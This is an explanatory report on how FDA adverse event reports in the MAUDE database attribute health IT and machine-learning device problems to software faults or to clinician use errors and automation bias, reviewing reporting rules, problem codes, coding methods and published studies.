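# Use errors and clinician reliance in FDA adverse event reports on health IT and machine-learning devices

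## How the FDA collects reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices sold in the United States, from hip implants to software that reads X-rays. It learns of problems with devices already on the market partly through medical device reports, each of which describes a death, injury or malfunction in which a device may have played a part. The FDA receives over two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files* page. Since 1999 it has published them in a searchable database called the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE).

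Some researchers use MAUDE to study health IT, the software and hardware that store, move or display clinical information, such as health records and drug-ordering systems. Others study machine-learning devices, which are FDA-authorized devices that use a model trained on data. Both groups read the reports to work out whether a problem came from the product or from how people used it. This is hard when the software gave a wrong answer and a clinician followed it, because both contributed to the outcome. Whether researchers can resolve such a case from a report depends a good deal on federal regulation, which determines who has to write the report and what information the form requires.

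### Who has to report, and when

Congress first provided for device reporting in 1976, and the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 extended the duty to hospitals and similar facilities, according to a 2014 FDA rule on govinfo. *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), Title 21, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires manufacturers, importers and "device user facilities" to report. These facilities include hospitals, nursing homes, ambulatory surgical facilities, and outpatient diagnostic and treatment facilities, but not physicians' offices, which therefore need not report software malfunctions. Distributors must keep records of incidents but need not submit them. Anyone else, including clinicians and patients, may report voluntarily. Some clinical software falls outside these rules.

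The deadlines differ by reporter, and the FDA tabulates them in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*:

| Reporter | Event | Goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 work days |
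| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| User facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| User facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |

User facilities also send the FDA a yearly summary by 1 January. The time limit for reporting an event starts when the reporter becomes aware of it. A hospital becomes aware when any of its medical personnel obtain information about the event.

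An injury counts as serious if it threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical intervention to prevent permanent impairment. A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim in its labelling, or otherwise fails to perform as intended. The manufacturer's reporting threshold was unchanged in the 2026 text of *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations.

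As the table shows, hospitals have no duty to report malfunctions, which matters a lot for software. If a hospital's software keeps producing wrong results but nobody has been seriously harmed yet, the hospital does not have to report the problem. It can report voluntarily to the FDA or complain to the manufacturer, which must then evaluate the complaint and decide whether the event is reportable.

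Under Part 803, a device "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury if it was or may have been a factor. The regulation lists failure, malfunction, improper or inadequate design, manufacture, labelling, and user error as ways this can happen. A hospital must therefore report a death that a nurse may have caused by pressing the wrong button, even if the device worked as intended. If nobody dies or is seriously injured, only a malfunction can trigger a mandatory report, and a user's mistake with a device that worked as intended is not a malfunction. The FDA learns of such near misses only if someone reports them voluntarily.

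A facility or company does not have to report an event if a qualified person, such as a physician, nurse, risk manager or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. It keeps its reasoning on file, where the FDA can inspect it but the public cannot. This exemption can leave out events in which a clinician trusted a wrong output, because a risk manager who attributes the event entirely to the clinician's poor judgement may never file a report.

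The manufacturer must investigate each event, evaluate its cause, and seek missing information from the hospital. The hospital has to report only what it reasonably knows and has no duty to investigate further. This arrangement seems sensible for a broken pump, which the manufacturer can take apart. It suits questions of reliance less well, because the evidence of what a clinician looked at and believed is in the hospital, while the duty to explain the event belongs to the company that sold the product. Under Part 803, a report is also not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its staff caused the event.

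### What one report contains

Mandatory reports follow the blocks of the standard Form FDA 3500A. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the contents of each block, which cover the patient, the event, the device, the person who first reported the event, and the manufacturer's own details and findings.

The manufacturer chooses one event type for each report, usually death, serious injury or malfunction, based on what it believes the device's part in the event was. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that a report whose narrative contains the word "death" may be correctly classed as another type if the reporter did not think the device was a factor.

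The device block holds the brand name, manufacturer, model and product code, which is the FDA's label for a type of device. People searching by category usually use the product code. The block also has a field for the operator, with choices such as health professional or lay user.

The word "reporter" can mean either the initial reporter or the submitter. The initial reporter is whoever first told the hospital or the company about the event. The form has a field for that person's occupation, and the FDA's codes include physician, nurse, biomedical engineer, risk manager and attorney. The submitter is the organisation that sent the form. MAUDE lists it as a manufacturer, importer, user facility or voluntary reporter.

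The submitter then chooses problem codes, the terms from FDA lists that best describe what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient.

Most of the useful detail is in the free text, or narrative. One field describes the event. Under Part 803, it should cover how the device was involved, the nature of the problem, the patient's follow-up treatment and any environmental conditions that may have mattered. A second field holds the manufacturer's additional narrative, typically its evaluation and its view of the cause. When a manufacturer files the report, it submits the text in both fields, although researchers often treat the first as the hospital's account and the second as the company's. MAUDE adds any later findings to the existing text.

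The form has no field for whether the user checked the output, overrode it or relied on it, so a reader can learn that a clinician accepted a wrong result only from the narrative. The FDA's *Human Factors* page on reporting notes that reporters often leave out details that would help identify what led to the event. Its example of a good description involves a nurse who, while changing the concentration of a drug in an infusion pump, misunderstood the default settings and accepted the wrong value as the final dose. The patient received three times the intended amount. The description includes the nurse's action, the misunderstanding and the pump feature that led to it.

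The FDA removes trade secrets, personal details, and the facility's identity before releasing reports, so researchers cannot contact the facility to clarify a narrative. Voluntary reports contain even less information in the downloadable files. They include the event section and the narrative, but the sections for the initial reporter and the manufacturer's findings are empty.

### The missing denominator

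MAUDE is a passive system, meaning that the FDA waits for others to send reports. The agency says nobody should use the data to calculate adverse event rates, track them over time, or compare devices. Its reasons are that events are under-reported, some reports are inaccurate, and the data lack verification that the device caused the event and information about how often people use each device. On its page for software developers, *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*, the agency adds that submissions may be biased.

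A little arithmetic shows how much this rules out. The number of reports on a device is roughly

reports = uses × events per use × share of events that someone reports

and MAUDE supplies only the left-hand side. Take two invented products that read scans. The first has 40 reports and the second has 10. If the first has read 4 million scans and the second 100,000, the second has ten times as many reports per scan. MAUDE holds neither of those usage figures. The same goes for trends. The FDA's files hold about 53,000 device records for 2000 and about 2.9 million for 2025, and that growth alone cannot tell anyone whether devices became more dangerous, sold more widely or drew more diligent reporting.

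MAUDE cannot give a rate, and it can show the true shares of events that came from users and from devices only if people report both kinds equally often. If 100 events of each kind occur, and reporters send in half of the device faults but one in twenty of the user errors, the database will contain 50 device faults and 5 user errors. User error will then appear to account for 9 percent of events when the true figure is half. These proportions are invented, but the rules on malfunctions and near misses give good reason to doubt that people report the two kinds equally often.

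Even the count of events in MAUDE is unreliable. A user facility, a distributor, a manufacturer and a volunteer may each report the same event, creating four records of it. The FDA also lets some manufacturers put many events into one summary report. Alyssa Zhou of the University of California, San Francisco, and colleagues found 159,503 events in 6,308 summary reports filed from July 2019 to June 2025, according to HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026). Manufacturers had mislabelled some of the reports or entered "1" as the number of events, which hid 11,902 events from counts.

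According to the FDA, a report alone does not show that the device contributed to the harm, and a causal link is especially hard to establish if nobody has verified the circumstances or examined the device. Reports can still show that a type of failure happens, and some are detailed enough to suggest how.

### The move to a new database in 2026

On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single site meant to replace seven databases. It opened with reports on drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency scheduled it to replace MAUDE in May. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the duty to report stays the same.

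The old database was still in use after that date. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) appeared on 15 July, and the FDA's programming interface for device reports showed an update dated 8 September. In October the agency was still in transition, according to UA.News' *In the US, 55% of summary medical device reports were filed late*. MAUDE's search page covers only the last ten years, and older reports are in the downloadable files, so the same query may return different reports when run in different years or on different sites.

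### Defects, use errors and automation bias

Several terms for what goes wrong between clinicians and software are easy to confuse, and an invented case helps separate them. An emergency department uses software that flags head scans with signs of bleeding. The instructions require physicians to look at every scan themselves. After an update, a coding fault swaps the results of two patients. The first has a clot and no bleeding, but his scan is flagged, and the physician withholds a clot-dissolving drug without opening the images. The second is bleeding, but her scan is not flagged, and the physician sends her home, again without opening the images.

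The coding fault is a software defect, meaning a fault in code, configuration or algorithm that makes a device behave other than intended. Withholding the drug is a commission error, which means acting on a machine's wrong output. Sending the second patient home is an omission error, which means failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Both errors may stem from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The bias, unlike the errors, has to be inferred from what happened, because the physician could have skipped the images for other reasons, such as a crashed viewer or a full waiting room.

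If the software has no defect but a technician types the wrong patient number, and the software's flag goes into the wrong chart, the mistake is a use error. A use error is an action or omission by the user that leads to a result neither the user nor the manufacturer intended. The FDA adds that poor device design may prompt such errors.

A model can also miss a bleed while its code runs as written. This is an algorithm error, a wrong or inaccurate result produced when a device processes its input. It is less clearly a malfunction under Part 803, because if the software is labelled as finding 95 percent of bleeds, an occasional miss arguably falls within specification.

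The FDA describes use errors in two ways, which give different answers on whether the physician who never opened the images committed one. Its page about reporting describes a use error as "not due to malfunction of the device". The swapped results were a malfunction, so the label hardly fits. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, instead requires that the result was "not caused solely by device failure". The physician would have caught the swap by glancing at the images, so the defect was not the sole cause, and the omission counts as a use error.

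## How a report comes to be coded as a use problem

The company or hospital that files a report chooses problem codes from an official list. Researchers who later study MAUDE read the narrative and sort the event into their own categories. Both can attribute an event to the user, but a submitter may attach several codes to one report, while researchers often settle on a single main cause.

### The codes that the submitter chooses

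On Form 3500A, hospitals and importers enter problem codes in box F10, and manufacturers enter them in box H6. The FDA takes the codes in its public files from both boxes. Manufacturers file most reports, so they usually choose the code.

According to the FDA, submitters choose the codes. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models predict the codes from a report's text, attributes the choice to coders at the agency, but the FDA's description is probably more reliable because it runs the system. If a manufacturer sends a follow-up report with new codes, MAUDE adds them to the old ones. A report first coded as a wrong reading and later as a mistake by the user can therefore show both codes, and the field does not distinguish the company's first impression from its final finding.

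The FDA reworked its list with the US National Cancer Institute's vocabulary service and explained to submitters how to choose among the new codes in a 2009 guide. The FDA's terms now largely correspond to those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group through which national regulators agree common rules. IMDRF guidance (2024) divides the vocabulary into four sets, covering the device problem, the component involved, the investigation of the cause, and the effect on the patient. Codes for device problems begin with the letter A, followed by up to three pairs of digits, and each further pair narrows the term.

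Despite their name, device problem codes also cover mistakes by users. "Use of Device Problem" is the general term, and others cover particular mistakes, such as "Improper or Incorrect Procedure or Method". For software there are "Computer Software Problem", "Application Program Problem" and "Computer Operating System Problem". The term for a wrong output, "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings", describes the result without specifying its cause.

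One widely used term, *Adverse Event without Identified Device or Use Problem*, applies when a patient seems to have been harmed although neither the device nor its use seems to have been at fault. This is the FDA's definition, as given in CISMeF, a catalogue of medical terms at Rouen University Hospital. The CISMeF entry also lists an older name, "No Known Device Problem", which did not mention use. Submitters who worked from the older name may have applied it to events in which the user made a mistake, so a search on this code across many years may mix two meanings.

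The table gives counts from openFDA, the agency's public programming interface, for reports on all devices from 7 June to 5 October 2026. All the terms are among the hundred most common.

| What the term describes | FDA term | Reports with the term |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result | Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings | 250,506 |
| No fault found | Adverse Event Without Identified Device or Use Problem | 71,178 |
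| Too little information | Insufficient Device Problem Information | 17,327 |
| No suitable term | Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available | 13,293 |
| Software | Computer Operating System Problem | 14,279 |
| Software | Computer Software Problem | 10,231 |
| Software | Application Program Problem | 4,477 |
| Use | Use of Incorrect Control/Treatment Settings | 9,528 |
| Use | Improper or Incorrect Procedure or Method | 7,248 |
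| Use | Use of Device Problem | 6,778 |
| Use | Device Handling Problem | 2,698 |

The term for events without any identified problem appears about seven times as often as "Computer Software Problem". openFDA's *Query syntax* explains that the interface counts the records that match each term, so a report with two codes is counted in two rows. Adding the counts for the four use terms would therefore not give the number of reports coded as use problems.

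Most of these reports also have nothing to do with clinical software. The second most common term, with 162,212 reports, is "Failure to Osseointegrate", meaning that an implant did not fuse with the bone. Like any counts from MAUDE, these figures cannot show whether software or users cause more problems.

None of the hundred most common terms describes a user who accepted a wrong result. If a clinician follows a wrong reading, the submitter can code the reading as wrong, the clinician's use of the device as improper, or both. Even both codes together would not establish that the clinician relied on the reading, because a report of a wrong setting that produced a wrong reading could carry the same two codes.

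After finishing its investigation, a manufacturer can also record the conclusion "Cause Traced to User". This is the clearest official statement that the fault lay in use, but the public cannot search for it. The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes the device problem code but not the investigation's conclusion, so readers learn of that conclusion only if the company repeats it in its narrative.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that nobody has formally assessed agreement between coders, though their own experiment gives an indirect hint. They trained models on about 299,000 reports to predict the codes of later reports from the event description and some details of the device. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses codes or adds wrong ones. The best model averaged 0.54 across all codes and 0.74 on the common ones. Part of the shortfall comes from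 rare codes with few examples to learn from. Part may come from submitters choosing different codes for similar events, but the experiment cannot separate the two.

### The Magrabi classification

Researchers who want to know why events happened usually read the narratives instead of relying on the official codes. For health IT, many use a classification that Farah Magrabi and colleagues developed from incident reports. Magrabi's group first tested it in Australia, then added categories of software problems from 30 months of FDA reports, and later checked it against 850 incidents from England's National Health Service and 90 from Australian general practices. *A health IT-related classification system*, from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, gives this history and reports that 10 of 18 incident investigations in a 2017 review had used the scheme.

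A coder begins by asking whether the event was mainly technical or mainly a matter of human factors, meaning how people interacted with the system. The coder then picks a subcategory. The Commission's version has 24 of these in four groups:

- Availability and infrastructure has nine, such as a network failure or a workstation that is down.
- Using the system has five, which are permissions, unfamiliarity or lack of training, use error, cognitive load, and unauthorised access.
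- Problems with the system has six, including wrong output, poor functionality or usability, and faulty local configuration.
- Transitions has four, such as software updates and the switch to paper during downtime.

The group for problems in using the system is broader than use error. It includes events such as a hacker stealing records, or a clinician being unable to see a test result because privacy rules restrict it to the doctor who ordered it. A study that reports the whole group as "human factors" will therefore count some events in which nobody made a mistake operating the software.

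The boundary with the technical categories is also blurred. The Commission lists a drop-down menu in a counterintuitive order as a usability problem, and a doctor prescribing the wrong medication as a use error. A doctor who picks the wrong drug because of a badly ordered menu fits both descriptions. The coder must decide whether the menu or the doctor's choice matters more, and a brief narrative may not mention the menu.

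Wrong output causes a similar difficulty. In the invented emergency department described earlier, a coding fault swapped two patients' results and the physician opened neither scan. The swap belongs under wrong output, but the physician's part does not clearly fit any category, since use error covers wrong entry and wrong retrieval of information. A coder could stretch retrieval to include images that nobody opened, as the Commission's example of a nurse who did not retrieve the last page of a discharge summary suggests. The event would then count as a use error, but the category still would not show that the physician had trusted the software.

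Researchers who applied the scheme to 266 reports on machine-learning devices kept its first step, the split between what they called device problems and use problems. They added categories for algorithm errors, errors in carrying out a task with the device, and contraindicated use, meaning use for a purpose or in a way that the device's labelling excludes. None of the three is specifically for accepting a wrong result.

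### Two coders and a kappa statistic

Because coding depends heavily on judgement, two people usually code the same reports independently. They then compare results, discuss disagreements and bring in a third person for any they cannot settle. The 266-report study used this method and also consulted a clinician when needed.

Before the discussion, researchers can measure how far the coders agreed. The raw percentage is misleading when one category is much larger than the other, because two people who nearly always choose the larger category will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

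κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 100 reports. Both call 88 of them device problems and 4 of them use problems. They disagree on the other 8, with each coder choosing "use problem" for 4 of these. Observed agreement is 0.92, but each coder chose "device problem" 92 times, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.853. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46. The coders agreed on almost all the device problems, but only 4 of the 8 reports that each called use problems were the same.

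The 266-report study, in which device problems made up 93 percent of events, describes how its coders reached consensus but gives no kappa. Readers cannot tell how many of its use problems the coders agreed on from the start and how many they settled through discussion. This matters for studies of reliance because coders often attribute only a small minority of events to users.

Even with a high kappa, two careful coders could both be wrong about the cause, because they read the same narrative, which the manufacturer has often written. The manufacturer may have left out what the clinician believed or wrongly blamed the user.

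### One cause or several

Coders gave each event in the 266 reports a single category, based on the root cause the reporter had identified or the most significant factor that led to the event. The results are easy to read because the categories add up to 100 percent. However, this method also gives the manufacturer a good deal of influence over the coding, since its account of the root cause may become the researchers' category.

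The coding rule has a large effect when an event has more than one cause. In a hypothetical set of 100 events, 60 involve only a device fault, 10 involve only a mistake in use, and 30 involve both. If coders treat any device fault as the root cause, they will report 90 percent device problems and 10 percent use problems. If they choose the last mistake before the harm, the figures become 60 and 40 percent. If they record every cause, 90 percent of events have a device problem and 40 percent have a use problem.

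Recording several causes per event works better for studying reliance, because when a clinician follows a wrong output, both the output and the decision to follow it contribute to the event. However, coders may add causes on thin evidence, and readers have to check whether a percentage refers to events or to problems. Recording several causes also does not help if the list has no category for accepting the output.

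### A false negative from coronary CT software

HeartFlow's software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries, is a real case. Doctors describe how badly a narrowing restricts flow with fractional flow reserve, the ratio of the pressure beyond the narrowing to the pressure before it. A value of 1 means no restriction, and 0.80 or lower usually counts as significant. Doctors traditionally measure the ratio by threading a wire into the artery, but HeartFlow estimates it from a CT scan. According to an FDA summary on the Innolitics site, the hospital sends the scan to HeartFlow, which builds a three-dimensional model of the arteries, simulates the flow and returns a report to the physician. Machine learning helps extract the anatomy, and a physics model then calculates the pressures.

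The 266-report study classes one false negative from software of this type as an algorithm error. The patient had suffered a heart attack involving two arteries, and the software gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, which indicated no significant restriction. A second analysis gave a value below 0.50 for one artery and 0.74 for the other. The patient had further tests and an emergency procedure to open the arteries.

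*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes another false negative, from a HeartFlow analysis on 18 January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the negative result had been wrong. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. HeartFlow filed the event as an injury, then investigated and attributed the false negative to an analyst's mistake rather than to the software.

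The two accounts could describe the same report, since both involve a false negative, a later correction and urgent treatment. Only the first gives flow values, and only the second gives a date and a MAUDE identifier, 8461676. Babic and colleagues found 101 reports for this product code, seven of them injuries, so the accounts could also describe separate events. If the narrative of report 8461676 contained the flow values 0.83 and 0.92, that would confirm they are the same.

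If both reports describe the same event, that event has two incompatible explanations, an algorithm error and a human mistake. If they describe different events, the reader still needs to know who made the mistake in the second. Babic and colleagues discuss it as an example of user error, but the analyst was probably not a user in the ordinary sense. When NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, considered the technology, its committee questioned whether the results were reproducible, given the part a "Case Analyst" plays in the modelling. Reviewers who followed this up reported that a quality-control process was in place. The analyst therefore appears to work on the result before the hospital receives it. To the physician, a mistake at that stage is a wrong output from the product, as a fault in the code would be.

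A third label, contraindicated use, is possible for the first event. According to a later NICE overview, the test is for suspected stable coronary disease and is not recommended for patients who have had a heart attack in the past month. A coder could choose this label if the heart attack came shortly before the scan, but the published account does not make the timing clear enough to decide.

None of these labels covers what the physician did with the result. The FDA defines this type of software as generating results "for use and review by a qualified clinician", so the physician's judgement is part of how the product should work. The physician might have cancelled a planned catheterisation after seeing the negative result, which would be a commission error, or might have distrusted the result because of the patient's symptoms and asked for the second analysis. In either case, a coder who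 had to choose one root cause would enter an algorithm error. According to the 266-report study, the report on its case did not describe whether the false negative affected the patient's care. Babic and colleagues do not describe what the physician decided between the negative result and the chest pain.

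## Studies of reports on health records and ordering systems

In *Using FDA reports to inform a classification for health information technology safety*, Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2012) extended their classification of health IT problems and attributed 96 percent of the problems in the FDA reports to machines and 4 percent to the interface between people and computers. Hospital staff who report on similar software blame its use far more often, and specialists who later re-read many of the same FDA reports found usability flaws in more than half of the events. The 4 percent figure therefore may not mean that misplaced trust in health records and ordering systems is a minor problem.

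### The early searches

Magrabi and colleagues searched 899,768 MAUDE reports from January 2008 to July 2010, matching keywords against the fields for brand name, generic name and manufacturer. They retrieved 1,100 reports. After removing duplicates and unrelated reports, they had 678, which described 436 events.

The researchers started with a 32-category version of the classification and checked some of the events for problems it did not cover. They added four technical categories: software functionality, system configuration, interface with other devices, and network configuration. Two coders then sorted the remaining events independently and could place an event in more than one category. In total, the events involved 712 problems, or about 1.6 per event.

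The 4 percent is therefore roughly 28 of the problems, not a share of events. Even if each came from a different event, only about 6 percent of the events would have involved an interface problem.

Forty-six percent of the events were hazardous circumstances, meaning situations that could have led to harm, such as an ordering system that fails to show a patient's allergies. Patients were harmed in 46 events (11 percent), and the researchers linked health IT to four deaths.

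For *Review of Reported Clinical Information System Adverse Events*, Myers, Jones and Sittig (2011) searched three FDA databases containing over 1.4 million reports in total, and found 120 unique reports on clinical information systems, from 32 manufacturers. The reports described missing or incorrect data, data displayed for the wrong patient, unavailable systems, and chaos during downtime. The researchers linked these events to the design, implementation, use and support of the systems. They took the small number of reports as a sign that too few people knew where to report such problems.

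### Clinicians who acted on wrong or missing data

Magrabi, Ong and colleagues (2011), in *Patient Safety Problems Associated with Heathcare Information Technology*, examined the 46 harm events separately and looked for clinically meaningful groupings. Three human-factors specialists later traced events from the same collection from the software to the clinician to the patient.

For *Building Usability Knowledge for Health Information Technology*, the specialists took 359 of the 678 reports, covering 242 events, that an earlier reading had marked as involving human factors. They looked for usability flaws, which are features of a system that make it hard or impossible for people to do what they need to do. For each flaw they noted what happened to the user and then to the patient. They accepted only links between flaws and effects that the reporter had described.

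They found a flaw in 229 events. In 150 of these, the reporter mentioned no consequence or said there was none. Only 46 narratives covered the whole sequence from flaw to user to outcome, and the specialists kept 36 in which the outcome concerned patient safety. Some of the 36 had no consequence for the patient, and at least one ended in death.

Thirty-one of the 36 involved software for ordering, recording or dispensing drugs. In 26 of the 31, information was wrong, ambiguous, altered, missing, illegible or impossible to find, and clinicians made mistakes in placing or carrying out orders, such as ordering a drug the patient was already getting.

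Four of the 36 events involved imaging systems, in which unavailable or unreliable information led to mistakes such as mixing up patients or making the wrong diagnosis. Another event involved an electronic scale whose unit of measurement was easy to change. The scale gave a wrong weight and the patient received a wrong dose, with no noticeable effect.

These events are the closest that studies of health records and ordering systems come to showing clinicians who relied on a wrong output. They differ from the invented case of the physician who never opened the head scans, because that physician could have checked the software's flag against the images. A doctor who reads an incomplete drug list in a health record may have nothing to compare it with, unless the patient remembers the missing drugs or a colleague knows about them. Automation bias is a weak explanation where the clinician had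 no practical way to check.

A few of the medication events involved a decision about whether to check. Some systems made checking or changing an order so awkward that clinicians avoided doing it, and ordering errors followed. Others did not warn about duplicate orders, and clinicians inadvertently ordered the same type of drug twice. That would be an omission error if the clinicians had been counting on a warning, but they may not have known about the other order. The specialists also found reports of users distrusting the system rather than relying on it.

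*Understanding Health Information Technology Induced Medication Safety Events by Two Conceptual Frameworks* (2019) covers only medication errors and identifies 152 MAUDE reports in which health IT contributed to one. It codes the contributing factors with a model by Sittig and Singh. Sittig also co-authored the 120-report study. The model's eight dimensions include hardware and software, clinical content, the human–computer interface, people, and workflow.

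More than one factor contributed in 65 percent of the reports. The most common dimensions in this study were clinical content, the interface and people, whereas Magrabi's count included almost no human or interface factors.

Differences between the two samples account for part of the contrast. The medication study included only reports in which a medication error had occurred, and such an error usually involves a person who prescribes, dispenses or gives a drug. Magrabi's 436 events included many hazards that never reached a patient.

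The researchers also used the information value chain, which follows an event from the information a clinician received to the decision and its effect on care. They found that wrong or missing information tended to lead to commission errors. They appear to use "commission error" more broadly than research on automation bias does, since they also apply it to decisions made without information that the system should have supplied. Still, the finding agrees with the 26 medication events that the human-factors specialists traced.

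The 152 reports probably cover only a small part of what happened. In 2015, Pennsylvania added the question "Did Health IT cause or contribute to this event?" to the form for its own patient safety reporting system, according to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority. The answers revealed hundreds of medication errors, Healthcare IT News reported in *State finds hundreds of medication errors linked to healthcare technology*. The FDA's form covers the device that the reporter names, so a reporter who thinks of an event as a medication error may never mention the software.

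### Later searches of MAUDE

In *Exploring Health Information Technology Events from FDA MAUDE Database* (2018), Yao, Kang and colleagues at the University of Texas in Houston searched reports from 2008 to 2016. They filtered the reports by keyword, and three experts read a sample of the matches. The group identified 2,234 reports on health IT and estimated that such reports made up 0.69 percent of MAUDE, compared with the 0.1 percent that Magrabi's group had found.

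The increase does not necessarily mean that health IT caused more problems. Yao and colleagues had widened the keyword list and revised the method of review, and their definition covered a lot of bedside equipment. The largest group, 662 reports, involved patient monitors that detect irregular heart rhythms or sound an alarm. Only 80 reports matched the keyword for computerised order entry and 49 matched the one for electronic health records, together at most 6 percent of the sample. Any figure for the causes of all 2,234 reports would mainly reflect other products.

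The three experts agreed well on whether a report concerned health IT, with kappa between 0.82 and 0.87, but they were not judging why the event had happened.

In a study of causes by members of the same group, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that hardware faults, software faults and user interface design often contributed to events, according to *Toward safer health care* (2019), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

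Two studies from the University of Victoria in Canada focused on vendors of health records and similar systems. Pequegnat's master's thesis, *An analysis of health information technology-related adverse events* (2019), sorted reports on the main US vendors into types of what she called technology-induced errors, including data entry, display visibility, alerts that did not appear, and faulty decision-support rules. The most common type was unexpected system behaviour, either in direct use or when exchanging data with another system. Three vendors accounted for 85 percent of the events, but counts from MAUDE cannot show that their products were worse.

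Her supervisor, Elizabeth Borycki, later led a study of the 2,900,950 reports submitted in 2019 and 2020. In *Complexity and Health Technology Safety*, Borycki, Farghali and Kushniruk (2022) found 269 that involved electronic health records from the six leading vendors, which held more than 90 percent of the market. Only 28 met their definition of a technology-induced error. All 28 had at least two contributing factors, and 11 had five. In one report, the software, its databases, its alerts, the clinicians' workflow and incomplete data entry all contributed to a possible wrong order for an opioid.

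Borycki and colleagues conclude that errors have become more complex since 2005, when most were simple. The older studies used different lists of factors and different samples, which weakens the comparison. Magrabi's coders had already counted 1.6 problems per event in reports from 2008 to 2010.

Estimates of the share of MAUDE reports that involve health IT vary greatly with the definition used. Myers and colleagues and Borycki and colleagues both found about one report in 11,000, in searches nearly ten years apart, while the Houston group's estimate is closer to one in 145. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, conclude from published studies that health IT events are increasing. The MAUDE estimates cannot confirm this because the teams counted different things.

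### Why Magrabi's group found 4 percent

Magrabi's group had earlier studied incidents that clinicians reported in public hospitals in one Australian state. Using the first version of the classification, the group attributed 45 percent of the problems to human–computer interaction, about eleven times the share in the FDA reports.

Figures from other collections are just as hard to reconcile with 4 percent. The trade magazine For The Record describes an analysis that began with 344 reported incidents involving health records, from August 2009 to May 2013. It found 74 incidents of unsafe technology and 25 of unsafe use, and 70 percent of incidents involved at least two dimensions of Sittig and Singh's model. According to *Exploring the Use of Persuasive System Design Principles*, Adams and colleagues read reports of 1,508 medication errors associated with health IT and traced 97 percent to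 usability issues, including data entry, alerts and workflow support.

*Building Usability Knowledge* sets Magrabi's 4 percent beside 16.77 percent from a study of medication errors at one hospital, but the comparable figure from that study is probably 98.1 percent. Pharmacy Times' *Systems problems among roots of tech related medication errors* describes what is almost certainly the same study. It reports that 17.1 percent of the hospital's 1,538 medication incidents were technology-related, and that 98.1 percent of those were user-related. Multiplying the two percentages gives 16.77 percent, so that figure is the share of all medication incidents that were user-related technology errors.

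| Reports | Where they came from | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magrabi and colleagues, 2012 | MAUDE, mostly manufacturers | Interface problems among 712 problems | 4% |
| The same group's Australian study | Clinicians in public hospitals | Interaction problems among computer problems | 45% |
| Analysis in For The Record | Incidents with health records | Unsafe use among 99 incidents | 25% |
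| Study in Pharmacy Times | One hospital's medication incidents | User errors among technology-related errors | 98% |
| Adams and colleagues | Medication error reports | Usability issues among 1,508 errors | 97% |

Magrabi's coders could assign several categories to an event, so a single-cause coding rule cannot explain the 4 percent. The classification explains little of the gap with the Australian study, because the FDA study started from the same scheme. The FDA study added four categories, all technical, which may have drawn a few events away from the human categories, but hardly enough to reduce 45 percent to 4.

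The reporting rules probably had some effect, because the duty to report does not cover near misses caused by a user's slip with working software. That would tilt the hazardous circumstances, which were 46 percent of the events, towards machine problems. But even if all the hazardous circumstances are removed and each of the 28 or so interface problems is assumed to come from a different one of the remaining 235 events, the share with interface problems rises only to about 12 percent. According to *Building Usability Knowledge*, the FDA also did not enforce its reporting requirements for health IT, so the rules may have shaped these reports less than they shape reports on pumps or implants.

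Who filed the reports probably explains more. *Building Usability Knowledge* describes the MAUDE reports as voluntary submissions by manufacturers. It says manufacturers gave insight into how software and hardware failed, while health professionals emphasised training and how a system fitted into clinical work. A manufacturer can examine its own code but may never learn what a nurse was looking at when she gave a drug.

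If problems in American hospitals had the same mix as in the Australian reports, with 55 machine problems for every 45 involving interaction, reporters would have to be about 20 times as likely to report a machine problem as an interaction problem to produce a split of 96 to 4. That difference is very large, and the Australian mix has biases of its own, so selective reporting may not be the whole explanation.

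Some pressures on reporting work in the opposite direction. In *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT*, Magrabi et al. point to "hold harmless" contract clauses, which protect software vendors from lawsuits and limit how freely people can raise software errors in public. Such clauses would tend to hide machine problems more than user mistakes.

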